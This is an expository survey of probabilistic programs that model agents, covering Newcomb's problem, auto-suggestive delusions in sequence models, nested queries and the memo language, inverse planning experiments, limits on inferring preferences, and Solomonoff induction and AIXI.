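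A probabilistic programming language can express both calculations and favours neither. The recommendation also depends on how the modeller writes the program. Suppose the program drew the action first and computed the prediction from it with 99 per cent accuracy. The joint distribution of action and prediction would be the same, but intervening on the action would now change the prediction, so causal decision theory would recommend one box. This program misdescribes the story, in which the prediction comes first. The original program also allows an intervention on the disposition, which again gives $990,000 and $11,000. Some decision theorists think the agent really chooses its disposition, so the modeller must decide which variable the agent controls as well as which operation it uses.

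In Newcomb's problem, planning as inference agrees with evidential decision theory. If the program conditions on receiving at least $1,000,000, the posterior probability that the agent took one box is 99 per cent. Tolpin and Dobkin connect this problem with Alice's mistake, since both involve treating a future event as a present observation. The choice between evidential and causal reasoning does not arise in Evans and colleagues' restaurant programs, because the agent draws its action at random and nothing else in the program depends on the cause of that draw. They did notice the issue, since the source file of their chapter contains a hidden note about whether to address evidential and causal decision theory.

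### When an agent's own actions become evidence

The same confusion can cause trouble without a predictor. In *Shaking the Foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues argue that it affects sequence models, such as language models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. If such a model learns from records of an expert at work and then acts by generating the expert's likely next action, it may treat its own output as evidence about things only the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting errors auto-suggestive delusions.

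Suppose an expert checks a rain gauge, then decides at six o'clock whether to water the lawn. If they don't water it then, they decide again at seven. Each time, they water with probability 0.9 if the night was dry and 0.1 if it rained. The records include the decisions but not the gauge readings. A model that has learned these patterns perfectly, and still gives rain a probability of 0.2, will water at six with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

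Suppose the model happens not to water at six. It chose at random, without a rain gauge reading, so its choice is not evidence about the weather. The probability of rain should stay at 0.2 throughout, and the model should water at seven with probability 0.74. In the records, however, the expert's failure to water at six is good evidence of rain, so a model that conditions on its own action raises the probability of rain to 0.18/0.26, or 0.69, and waters at seven with probability only 0.35. If it fails to water again, its probability of rain rises to 0.95.

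Ortega and colleagues solve this problem by treating the model's past actions as interventions. The actions still have effects, and later observations still count as evidence, but the model infers nothing about hidden causes from the choice of action. The POMDP update already works this way, because it draws the earlier state from the old belief regardless of the action. The problem also disappears if the expert acts only on information available to the model, since the expert's actions then reveal nothing further.

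A sequence model has no separate line of code for its actions that a programmer could edit, so it has to learn the difference between conditioning and intervening in training. Ortega and colleagues show that supervised learning can teach either operation. The model learns to condition when it is corrected against what the expert actually did. To learn to intervene, it needs counterfactual corrections, which are based on what the expert would have done where the model acted for itself.

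## How can one agent's program contain beliefs about another agent?

In the previous section, Alice wanted to meet Bob at one of two bars, and her program assumed he would pick the first bar with a probability of 55 per cent. But Bob wants to meet Alice too, so he will think about where she is likely to go. Alice's program can model his thinking with a nested query that returns a distribution over his choices. *Social cognition*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that the query operator in WebPPL is an ordinary function, so it can appear anywhere a function can, including inside another query.

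### The meeting game

Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2014), in *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*, introduced nested queries with this game, which goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Alice and Bob can't communicate. In this version, both start with a leaning of 0.55 towards the first bar:

```
leaning() = if flip(0.55) then "first" else "second"

alice(n) = query {
  mine = leaning()
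  his  = draw(bob(n - 1))
  condition(mine == his)
  return mine
}

bob(n) = if n == 0 then query { return leaning() } else query {
  mine = leaning()
  hers = draw(alice(n))
  condition(mine == hers)
  return mine
}
```

Alice picks a bar according to her leaning, imagines where Bob would go, and keeps only the runs in which they meet. Bob does the same with an imagined Alice, except at level 0, where he just follows his leaning.

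Suppose the imagined person goes to the first bar with probability p. Runs in which both go there have probability 0.55 × p, and runs in which both go to the second have probability 0.45 × (1 − p). Each level of reasoning therefore multiplies the odds of going to the first bar by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22.

| Reasoner | Imagines | Odds of the first bar | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bob(0)` | nobody | 1.22 | 0.55 |
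| `alice(1)` | `bob(0)` | 1.49 | 0.60 |
| `bob(1)` | `alice(1)` | 1.83 | 0.65 |
| `alice(2)` | `bob(1)` | 2.23 | 0.69 |

*Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (Jacobs, Széles and Stein, 2025) derives the general formula. The distribution for `alice(n)` comes from raising each probability in the shared leaning to the power 2n and rescaling. For `bob(n)`, the power is 2n + 1. For `alice(10)`, the probability of the first bar is 0.98.

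The two converge because each level counts the same small leaning again. If the leaning were exactly 0.5, each level would multiply the odds by 1, so more levels would not break the tie. Tolpin and Dobkin's objection to the simpler bar model also applies to this one.

*Reasoning about "Reasoning about Reasoning"* (Zhang and Amin, 2022) uses a version with two cafés, in which Alice favours Café A with probability 0.8 and Bob with probability 0.45. At level 1, Alice's probability of going to Café A falls to 0.77 because she takes Bob's leaning into account. Bob's rises to 0.73, even though he leans slightly towards Café B. At level 8, Alice goes to Café A more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

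Without the argument n, `alice` would call `bob`, which would call `alice` again, and no query would return. Zhang and Amin interpret the limit that n sets as a sign of bounded rationality, since people don't follow "she thinks that I think" very far either. Agents that predict each other without such a limit need a different construction.

### Keeping two sets of beliefs apart

Suppose an agent turned on the sprinkler last night and knows that it did not rain. In the morning its neighbour sees only that the grass is wet. The agent can model the neighbour's beliefs like this:

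```
rain      = false
sprinkler = true
wet       = rain or sprinkler
neighbour = query {
  rain2      = flip(0.2)
  sprinkler2 = flip(0.1)
  condition((rain2 or sprinkler2) == wet)
  return rain2
}
```

The neighbour's credence in rain is 0.71, although it did not rain. The inner query has its own variables for the weather and the sprinkler, and takes only `wet` from outside, because that is all the neighbour saw. If the programmer had used the outer `rain` in the inner query, the neighbour's credence would be 0, and the agent could not explain why the neighbour decides not to water his own garden.

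Evidence in the inner query can also wrongly change the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the agent has not seen the lawn, gives wet grass a probability of 0.28, and imagines the neighbour looking at it. The neighbour's query conditions on a match between his imagined lawn and the real one. A match has probability 0.28 if the lawn is wet and 0.72 if it is dry. Without a boundary around the inner query, these probabilities would reweight the agent's own runs. Its credence in wet grass would fall to 0.28²/(0.28² + 0.72²), or about 0.13, merely because it imagined somebody looking at the lawn.

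The inner query prevents this by rescaling its own distribution. It divides by 0.28 when the lawn is wet and by 0.72 when it is dry, which cancels the unwanted weights and keeps the agent's credence at 0.28.

### What a nested query means

In an ordinary query, the total probability of the evidence is the same for every run, so a theory of the language can use unscaled weights and rescale them at the end. Zhang and Amin point out that this fails for nested queries, because the inner query's total may depend on random choices in the outer program, as it does for the neighbour.

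This makes it hard to define precisely what such programs mean. Earlier definitions first specified the result and weight of a single run for a given sequence of random choices, then added up the weights of all possible runs. With nested queries, the first step requires the second, because the weight of one outer run depends on a total over all the inner runs. Recursion makes the problem worse because an inner program may never halt.

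Zhang and Amin define both stages together and index them by the number of steps a program may take, which keeps the definition from being circular. They prove that the results approach a limit as the number of steps grows, and they define the program's meaning as this limit. Their language includes continuous distributions, weighted evidence and unrestricted recursion, and they checked the core of the work in the Coq proof assistant.

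With this definition, one can prove that two pieces of code are interchangeable, meaning that replacing one with the other in any larger program leaves the program's output distribution unchanged. For example, the programs for two route-planning robots are proved equivalent even though some code sits inside a nested query in one and outside it in the other. WebPPL's default algorithm runs one much faster than the other, so a programmer can safely choose the faster one.

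The meeting game is the standard first example of nested queries, but it gives the same answer without the nesting. Since Alice and Bob can't communicate, nothing Alice draws at random affects her model of Bob, so the inner total is the same in all her runs. Jacobs and colleagues reach the same conclusion with diagrams in which nested boxes merge into one. In the shared-leaning version, `alice(2)` therefore gives the same answer as a program that tosses four coins with a bias of 0.55 and keeps the runs in which all four agree. Removing the nesting from the neighbour example, however, would change the answer.

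### Why nesting is expensive and can mislead

In the meeting game, a rejection loop accepts about half its attempts. Each attempt needs a fresh draw from the level below, which runs its own loop, so the work nearly doubles with each level. One draw from the tenth level above `bob(0)` takes about 650 draws from `bob(0)` on average. Storing each level's distribution avoids the repetition here, because there are only two bars. But if the inner query depends on something in the outer run, such as a temperature that the neighbour reads, the program needs a separate inner query for each value.

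In the previous section, a softmax agent chose option A (4 or 0 with equal chance) over option B (always 3) 27 per cent of the time. Sampling can also bias this result if, in each run, the agent estimates A's expected utility by averaging a few random outcomes, then uses the exponential of that average as a weight.

| Outcomes averaged in each run | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 10 | 31.0% |
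| 100 | 27.3% |
| Exact expected utility | 26.9% |

The estimates of A's utility are right on average, but their exponentials are too high on average, because overestimates raise the exponential more than underestimates lower it. With ten outcomes per run, the agent's answer settles at 31 per cent however many outer runs it performs. Halving the total error takes twice as many inner samples and four times as many outer runs, or eight times the work instead of the usual four.

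Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, reported that existing systems produced inconsistent estimates for nested queries, meaning that more sampling need not lead to the right answer. He set out conditions under which nested estimates converge. A user who doesn't know these conditions may assume that a stable answer is correct.

### A chase through Bremen

In the meeting game, each agent makes only one decision. In *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs*, Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate (2018) applied nested queries to a simulated chase in which one agent must keep updating its plans. A chaser searches for a runner on a map of Bremen. The chaser can see within a 45-degree cone, except where buildings block the view, and doesn't know where the runner started or is going. The runner knows the chaser's current position, as if from a police scanner,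 but not its plans.

Before each step, the chaser imagines possible routes for itself and the runner, giving more weight to routes on which it would see the runner for longer. The imagined runner has its own query, in which it imagines where the chaser might go and prefers routes that would keep it out of sight. The chaser in that query heads for random destinations without thinking about anyone, so it ends the recursion as `bob(0)` does.

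Seaman and colleagues compared this full model with simpler versions. A naive runner heads for its destination without considering the chaser, and the simpler chaser assumes that every runner is naive. They ran each pairing 50 times and counted the runs in which the chaser detected the runner:

| | Naive runner | Evasive runner |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser that expects a naive runner | 49 of 50 (98%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
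| Chaser that expects an evasive runner | 49 of 50 (98%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |

Evasion clearly helps the runner. The simpler chaser tends to wait in the centre of the map, where most short routes cross, and the evasive runner goes round the edge. It is less certain that deeper reasoning helps the chaser. Seaman and colleagues describe 56 per cent as significantly higher than 36 per cent but report no statistical test, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07. Expecting an evasive runner did not hurt the chaser's performance when the runner was naive, but detection was already at 98 per cent, which left little room for improvement.

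They avoided the bias described above by averaging the exponentials of the outcomes instead of taking the exponential of the average. Their estimate of the average of the exponentials is unbiased for any number of imagined runners. But the same weighting made an agent too optimistic in the previous section, so the chaser may prefer a risky route to one that is better on average.

Modelling two agents can also take a lot of computation. In a separate test, Seaman and colleagues divided a budget of 2,048 samples per step between imagined chaser routes and imagined runners. They ran each of seven such divisions ten times, over 28 steps, which took just over four million calls to the route planner. Imagining more runners for each chaser route generally produced fewer outlying estimates, but the estimates became less reliable when the number of chaser routes fell to 16.

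### memo, a language for reasoning about reasoning

Programmers can easily mix up two agents' variables when they write these models by hand. Suppose Ali goes to the first of two bars with probability 0.55, and Zoe gets a utility of 10 if she meets him. A programmer might sample a bar for each of them and weight the run by exp(10) if the bars match. This program predicts that they meet more than 99.9 per cent of the time, as if Zoe knew where Ali was. Her expected utilities for the two bars are 5.5 and 4.5. If she chooses by softmax with α = 1, she picks the first bar 73 per cent of the time and meets Ali only 52 per cent of the time.

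Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum, in *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought*, describe the opposite case, in which Zoe wants to avoid Ali. A similar WebPPL program assigns zero probability to their meeting, as if Zoe could control where Ali went. In both cases, the cause is that WebPPL has random variables but no agents, so it can't distinguish a choice Zoe makes from one she can only guess at.

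The language memo, which Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, makes that distinction part of its grammar. Zoe's search for Ali looks like this, where `chance` is 0.55 for the first bar and 0.45 for the second:

```
Zoe: thinks[
  Ali: chooses(place in Bars, wpp=chance(place))
]
Zoe: chooses(spot in Bars, wpp=exp(E[10 if spot == Ali.place else 0]))
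```

Every statement names an agent. `chooses` makes a random choice, and `wpp` means "with probability proportional to". `thinks` contains the agent's own model of the world, which may include another `thinks`. `E[...]` averages over whatever the agent is unsure about. `knows` gives the agent the true value of a variable, and `observes` updates its beliefs on evidence.

An agent in memo can base a choice only on quantities it knows. Zoe knows her own expected utility but not Ali's location, so if the programmer leaves out `E[...]`, memo reports an error instead of running the program. The developers of memo say that some projects have needed at most a third as much code and some models have run at least 3,000 times faster. These are their own best cases, and the speed comes partly from graphics processors.

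### Is a theory of mind a programming language?

Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states a theory of mind. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such a theory is a domain-specific language, a small programming language designed for one kind of task. On this view, thinking about Zoe and Ali is like writing a program in memo, and memo is a first approximation of an adult's theory of mind.

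Chandra and colleagues start from the variety of situations people can understand. A program about Zoe and Ali describes one situation, and a different number of people or levels of thought requires another program. A Bayesian network has a fixed set of nodes and can't represent one inference inside another. A general language such as WebPPL can express all these situations, but it also lets a programmer accidentally write a program in which Zoe can read minds. Chandra and colleagues therefore treat memo's restrictions as the theory, because they rule out programs that make no sense as descriptions of minds.

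Such a language also separates knowledge of minds from other knowledge. In one example, an agent jumps on its way to a target while a screen hides the ground beneath it. Most people infer a wall behind the screen, because jumping would otherwise waste effort. The model uses an existing physics simulator to calculate the effort and memo for the psychology, although the developers of the two systems had never been in contact.

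In another example, Travis, who lives in San Diego, buys a plane ticket to visit a friend at a University of California campus. The large language model DeepSeek v4 listed the campuses, estimated how attractive each way of travelling would be, and wrote a memo program. The program's result was that Travis was probably not going to nearby Irvine. Chandra and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept, and the conclusion about Travis depends on the language model's estimates.

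Chandra and colleagues' main psychological evidence comes from false beliefs. In a classic experiment, a child finds that a sweet box contains a pencil and has to predict what a friend who hasn't looked inside will expect. Adults say sweets, but three-year-olds usually say a pencil. Chandra and colleagues remove `thinks` and `observes` from memo to get a smaller language, memo-junior, which can't give the friend a separate belief about the box. The closest available program uses `knows`, which gives the friend access to the true contents, so the program predicts that the friend will expect a pencil.

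memo-junior can still represent other people's desires, because the statement for desires, `wants`, doesn't contain a second model of the world. This fits experiments in which young children offered an adult the broccoli she seemed to like instead of the crackers they preferred themselves. Chandra and colleagues add that `knows` is simpler and faster than the other two statements, and more common in practice. It appears 87 times in memo's 24 published example models, compared with 43 for `thinks` and 39 for `observes`. They connect this with evidence that people understand knowledge before they understand belief.

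The keyword counts are weak evidence about children, since they describe what adult researchers chose to model. The result for the sweet box follows almost directly from removing `thinks`. Chandra and colleagues stipulate that three-year-olds fail because they can't represent false beliefs, though they acknowledge that much about this development is disputed. The proposal would gain more support if memo-junior predicted a pattern of errors that nobody had yet looked for. It also needs to allow each adult more than one language, because people can follow a story about a mind-reader, which memo rules out. The earlier paper suggests handling omniscient characters by dropping the rule that agents must know what they base their choices on.

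Chandra and colleagues say that memo is one example of a class of hypotheses and was not designed to be the best of them, and that researchers still need ways to measure which language fits people best. They leave open whether knowledge about memory, pain, personality or social groups belongs to a theory of mind. They suggest that children might acquire `thinks` by noticing that it improves their predictions, or by learning words for mental states, but they have not built a model that does so. They also have not specified the full range of languages that would count as theories of mind.

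## Can an agent's beliefs and goals be inferred from its behaviour?

In the meeting game, the modeller wrote Bob's leaning into Alice's program. Someone watching a stranger has no such information and has to work backwards from what the stranger does. Inverse planning means inferring an agent's beliefs and goals by conditioning a program for how it chooses on the actions it actually took. By Bayes' rule,

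P(B, G | A) ∝ P(A | B, G) × P(B, G),

where A is the agent's actions, B its beliefs and G its goals. The first factor comes from running the agent's program forwards, usually with softmax choice. The second is the observer's prior over what the agent might believe and want.

An agent's beliefs may change as it acts. For a sequence of actions, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) multiplies the probabilities of each action, each change in the world and each change in the agent's belief, then sums over the states of the world that the observer can't see.

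### A walk past an open café

Suppose Nadia leaves her office at noon, walks past an open café and buys lunch from a food truck further on. She may dislike the café, or she may like it but wrongly believe that it is shut. The observer gives each of these a prior probability of 0.2, independently of the other. Lunch from the truck is worth 3 to Nadia. Lunch at the café is worth 6 if she likes it and 0 if she doesn't, and trying a locked door is also worth 0. The observer's program is:

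```
query {
  likes       = flip(0.8)
  thinks_open = flip(0.8)
  condition(nadia(likes, thinks_open) == "truck")
  return (likes, thinks_open)
}
```

The function `nadia` makes a softmax choice with α = 1. If she likes the café and thinks it is open, she goes to the truck with probability 1/(1 + e³), or 0.047. In the other three cases the probability is 0.953.

| Nadia on the first day | Prior | After she passes the café | If she goes in the next day | If she passes it again |
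|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it, thinks it is open | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Dislikes it, thinks it is open | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Likes it, thinks it is shut | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Dislikes it, thinks it is shut | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

After the first day, dislike alone and a false belief alone are equally probable explanations. Watching her on more days would not help tell them apart if her belief stayed the same, because both predict the same choice every time.

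The last two columns assume that the observer then hears a colleague tell Nadia that the café is open. If she goes in the next day, the credence that she likes it rises to 0.95, and the credence that she had thought it was shut rises to 0.80. If she passes it again, she probably dislikes it. The credence that she had thought it was shut then falls to 0.23, close to its prior, because her dislike already explains why she passed it on the first day.

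### Aliens in a maze

People infer beliefs and goals from behaviour all the time, and psychologists have tested whether inverse planning predicts their judgements. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people short animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a maze with a wall and three marked goals. Each animation paused before the alien reached a goal, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The inverse-planning models assumed that the alien knew the whole maze, so they inferred only its goal.

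Participants took into account routes that the alien could have chosen but didn't. If the wall was solid, an alien walking round it might be heading for goal A or goal B. But if it had a gap on the direct route to B, participants treated walking round it as evidence against B.

Baker and colleagues compared three inverse-planning models with a simple heuristic, which assumes the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make several journeys and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with the participants' average judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

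| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic did almost as well as the best model. Its errors came from animations in which the latest step fitted A and B equally well but the earlier route favoured one of them. Participants used the earlier evidence, which the heuristic ignores.

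The third experiment separates the models more clearly. When the alien kept making a detour through the same spot from different starting points, participants increasingly expected it to go there again. A model with stops can explain almost any single detour, but it gives stops a lower prior probability, so the probability it assigns to a stop at that spot also grows with repetition. No single model did best in all three experiments. A modeller also has to decide what kinds of goal are possible before inferring an agent's goal.

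### Food trucks

A later study, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), also examined how people infer beliefs. In its example, a student is looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots and three possible food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican). He can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People infer that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck was in the far spot, although it appears nowhere in the scene.

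The model treats the student as a POMDP agent who updates his belief from what he can see and loses a little utility with each step. The observer's program jointly infers the student's initial belief and his utility for each truck. Two rival models each change one part of this model: one assumes that the student always knows where the trucks are, and the other removes the loss of utility from walking. A third rival has no mental states and predicts ratings directly from movement towards or away from each truck.

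In the first experiment, Baker and colleagues analysed ratings from 16 people on 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people had to infer the locations of three unseen food carts from someone's search. They knew that the searcher preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. If the searcher looked north, then west, and returned north, participants overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart in the west. The searcher would have had no reason to leave an open Afghani cart, or to go back for Colombian food with one spot still unchecked.

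| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing either part of the model also worsens inferences that don't seem to depend on that part. The model with no penalty for walking can represent false beliefs, but it can't infer them well, because a wasted walk is no longer evidence of them.

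Two details weaken the result. Movement cues predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, although their weights had to be fitted separately for each experiment. The full model's success in predicting desire ratings came almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of path. Within a type, its predictions were almost unrelated to people's ratings.

Baker and colleagues left out five of the original 78 scenarios because these did not fit the assumption that the agent is rational. The first experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people interpret behaviour that looks irrational.

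### Ignorant and inconsistent agents

An observer who treats all errors as random will infer that Fred, the smoker who keeps trying to quit, wants to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman therefore included systematic errors in the program that models the agent, and inferred these errors along with the agent's preferences (*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, 2015).

An agent with a false belief plans from a belief state that gives the true state a low probability. To model hyperbolic discounting, the function that chooses an action takes a delay d as an extra input. When a naive agent simulates its next choice, it sets the delay to d + 1, whereas a sophisticated agent resets it to 0. The observer has a prior over the agent's beliefs, its utilities, its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), the discount rate k and the softmax parameter α.

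One of the two walkers from the earlier section on choice heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. An observer who knows that her beliefs are accurate can infer that either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive discounter. If she is naive, she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

The other walker takes a longer route to the café, perhaps to avoid temptation. But if a noodle shop on that route is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The observer can't infer how much she likes noodles without also inferring what she believed. If she thought the shop was closed, the observer can't learn anything about her taste for noodles from her route.

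Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's explanations. A group of 120 people, who knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had previously seen her choose the café, rated temptation as the best explanation for both walks. Another 71 people, who had neither kind of information, wrote their own explanations. For each walk, the three explanations that the model ranked highest were also the three that people gave most often. False beliefs and simple preferences came ahead of temptation, which explains the walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

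In a third test, an agent chose doughnuts twice and the vegetarian café once, taking the long route to the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a version without discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people, 27 (54 per cent) thought the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the model, but such a small majority could easily be due to chance.

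### Why behaviour does not fix both goals and errors

An observer who allows for irrationality can explain the same action in many more ways. Suppose Nadia hates the food from the truck, but tends to choose whatever she likes least. This explanation reverses the signs of α and every utility, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. She still walks past the café with probability 0.953, so no amount of watching her will distinguish this explanation from the ordinary one.

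Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function, which says what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour regardless. More data can't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

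The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, because one only has to apply the planner to the reward. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that limit:

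| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| The person wants nothing | Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward |
| The person wants to do exactly what they do | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| The person wants to avoid doing what they do | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

A sensible account of a person is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they would pay for chocolate and for wine. A preference for simplicity would then favour the absurd accounts. It also can't separate the sensible account from one in which the person has the opposite goals and acts against them, because reversing both adds almost nothing to the program's length.

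The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages that can briefly express basic operations, such as choosing the largest number or reversing a sign. They also conjecture that the sensible account is longer. Their evidence is that people disagree about what is rational, even in Allais's example, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating goals from errors.

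An observer can still predict what Nadia will do despite this ambiguity, because all these explanations imply the same actions. But the ambiguity matters to someone who wants to help her, because an assistant that accepted the mirror-image explanation would try to keep her away from the food she likes.

### Assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. The programs above contain such assumptions. For example, Evans and colleagues consider only agents that tend to choose what they value more, with a few specific errors, which excludes the perverse planner. Choosing a plausible set of planners makes the problem manageable, but a poor choice can lead to wrong conclusions.

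A less restrictive approach starts with a planner that is rational apart from random noise and lets it adapt to systematic errors in the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising. Another option is to explain biases as sensible uses of limited computing power in the environment where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and note that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for.

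An observer might also ask Nadia what she likes. Her answer is strong evidence if people usually tell the truth about their tastes, but that is another assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. A perverse planner could produce false answers.

The theorem concerns an observer who sees only behaviour, so looking inside the agent provides a different kind of evidence. If Nadia were a WebPPL program, her source code might contain one function for utilities and another for choosing, and a reader could see which signs they used. The parts of a brain aren't labelled like this, so a scientist would need some account of what makes one of them a goal.

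### Harder tasks

The probability of an action depends on the alternatives to it. A modeller can list every move in a maze, but nobody has listed the alternatives in ordinary life. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses a language model to generate them and to score features relevant to their utility. *AutoToM* (2025) also automates the choice of agent model, proposing one and adjusting it before inferring the agent's mental states.

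Beliefs also become harder to represent as the world grows. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) gives the agent a separate distribution for the location of each object. For ten objects and twenty places, this takes 200 probabilities instead of about ten trillion, one for each possible arrangement. But an agent with separate distributions can't believe the keys and the wallet are probably together without also having an opinion about where they are.

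*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) tests goal inference with building blocks instead of mazes. Participants saw an agent's action on a set of blocks and judged which of two final structures it intended to build. In other trials they inferred its actions. The predictions of the paper's model, GenEA, had a correlation of 0.88 with participants' judgements, significantly higher than those of rival models, which included a simple heuristic and a robotics planner. This shows that models of goal inference can match people's judgements in tasks other than mazes, though choosing between two structures is a much narrower problem than working out what a stranger wants.

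### Prediction and internal workings

All the correlations in this section compare a model with human observers, so they measure how well it predicts people's interpretations of behaviour, which may themselves be wrong. Baker and colleagues acknowledge in the food-truck study that people may expect others to be rational in situations where they aren't, and a model that makes the same mistake would correlate well with people's judgements.

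A high correlation between the model's output and observers' judgments does not show that observers carry out the model's calculations. Baker and colleagues claim only that people's conclusions about beliefs and desires depend on each other as the model describes. Their program evaluates every combination of belief and desire at once. A person could instead guess the beliefs, infer the desires from them, and then go back to correct the beliefs.

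A model can also predict an agent's behaviour without matching how the agent produces it. Suppose one walker works out the best route to a food truck each day, while another follows a list of routes written by the first. Inverse planning attributes the same beliefs and goals to both, and predicts both perfectly until the truck moves. The first walker then finds a new route, while the second goes to the old parking spot. If the list also covered every place the truck might move to, we could not tell the walkers apart by their behaviour, even though only the first one plans.

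## What happens when an agent must predict itself or an equal?

In the meeting game, each agent assumes the other reasons less deeply than it does, and a counter ends the recursion. If two agents of equal depth meet, each underestimates the other. Without the counter, the recursion never ends, and an agent that predicts itself can face the same problem. Theorists have mostly studied this with idealised agents that have unlimited computing power, so that a failure to predict an equal can't be due to lack of time.

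### Every program as a hypothesis

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a method of prediction that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. It is itself a short probabilistic program:

```
predict(data) = query {
  program = draw_program()
  output  = run(program)
  condition(output starts with data)
  return the next bit of output
}
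```

The function `draw_program` tosses a fair coin for each bit, so it produces a particular program of L bits with probability 2^(−L), which gives shorter programs a higher prior probability than longer ones.

Suppose eight nights were alternately dry and wet, ending with a wet one. A 20-bit program prints the alternating pattern forever, and a 30-bit program prints it for eight nights and then prints "wet" forever. The first has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the second. If these were the only hypotheses, the credence that the next night is dry would be 1,024/1,025, or 99.9 per cent.

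If some program generates the data, this method learns to predict them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard guarantee, which limits the total loss over all predictions. The loss on each prediction is zero if the method gave the correct bit a probability of 1, one bit if it gave 1/2, and two bits if it gave 1/4. If the program that generates the data is 1,000 bits long, the total loss is at most 1,000 bits, however long the data continue.

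The query can't run, because some random programs print a few bits and then loop forever. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) notes that the predictions can still be approximated. A computer can run all programs in parallel, a few more steps at a time, and add up the weights of those that have matched the data so far. Its estimates approach the right values, but it can't determine how close they are.

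No method can compute the predictions exactly. If a program could, a second program could run a copy of it on the bits so far and print whichever bit the copy gives the lower probability. The predictor would lose at least one bit on every prediction, so its total loss would grow without limit. But the second program is also a hypothesis of finite length, and the total loss can't exceed that length, so no such predictor exists.

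### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an agent that plans with a belief of this kind. At each step it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. Its hypotheses are programs that read the agent's actions and print percepts. At step t, it chooses the action aₜ that maximises

Σ max Σ ... max Σ (rₜ + ... + rₘ) × W(e₁...eₘ | a₁...aₘ).

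Each Σ runs over the possible next percepts, each max runs over the possible next actions, and m is the last step. W is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that print e₁...eₘ when given the actions a₁...aₘ. AIXI is therefore much like the POMDP agent described earlier, with every program as a possible world.

AIXI is also uncomputable. Solomonoff's predictions can be approximated, but AIXI's exact choices may not be computable even by a procedure that can revise its answer forever, according to Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe he is inside the game.

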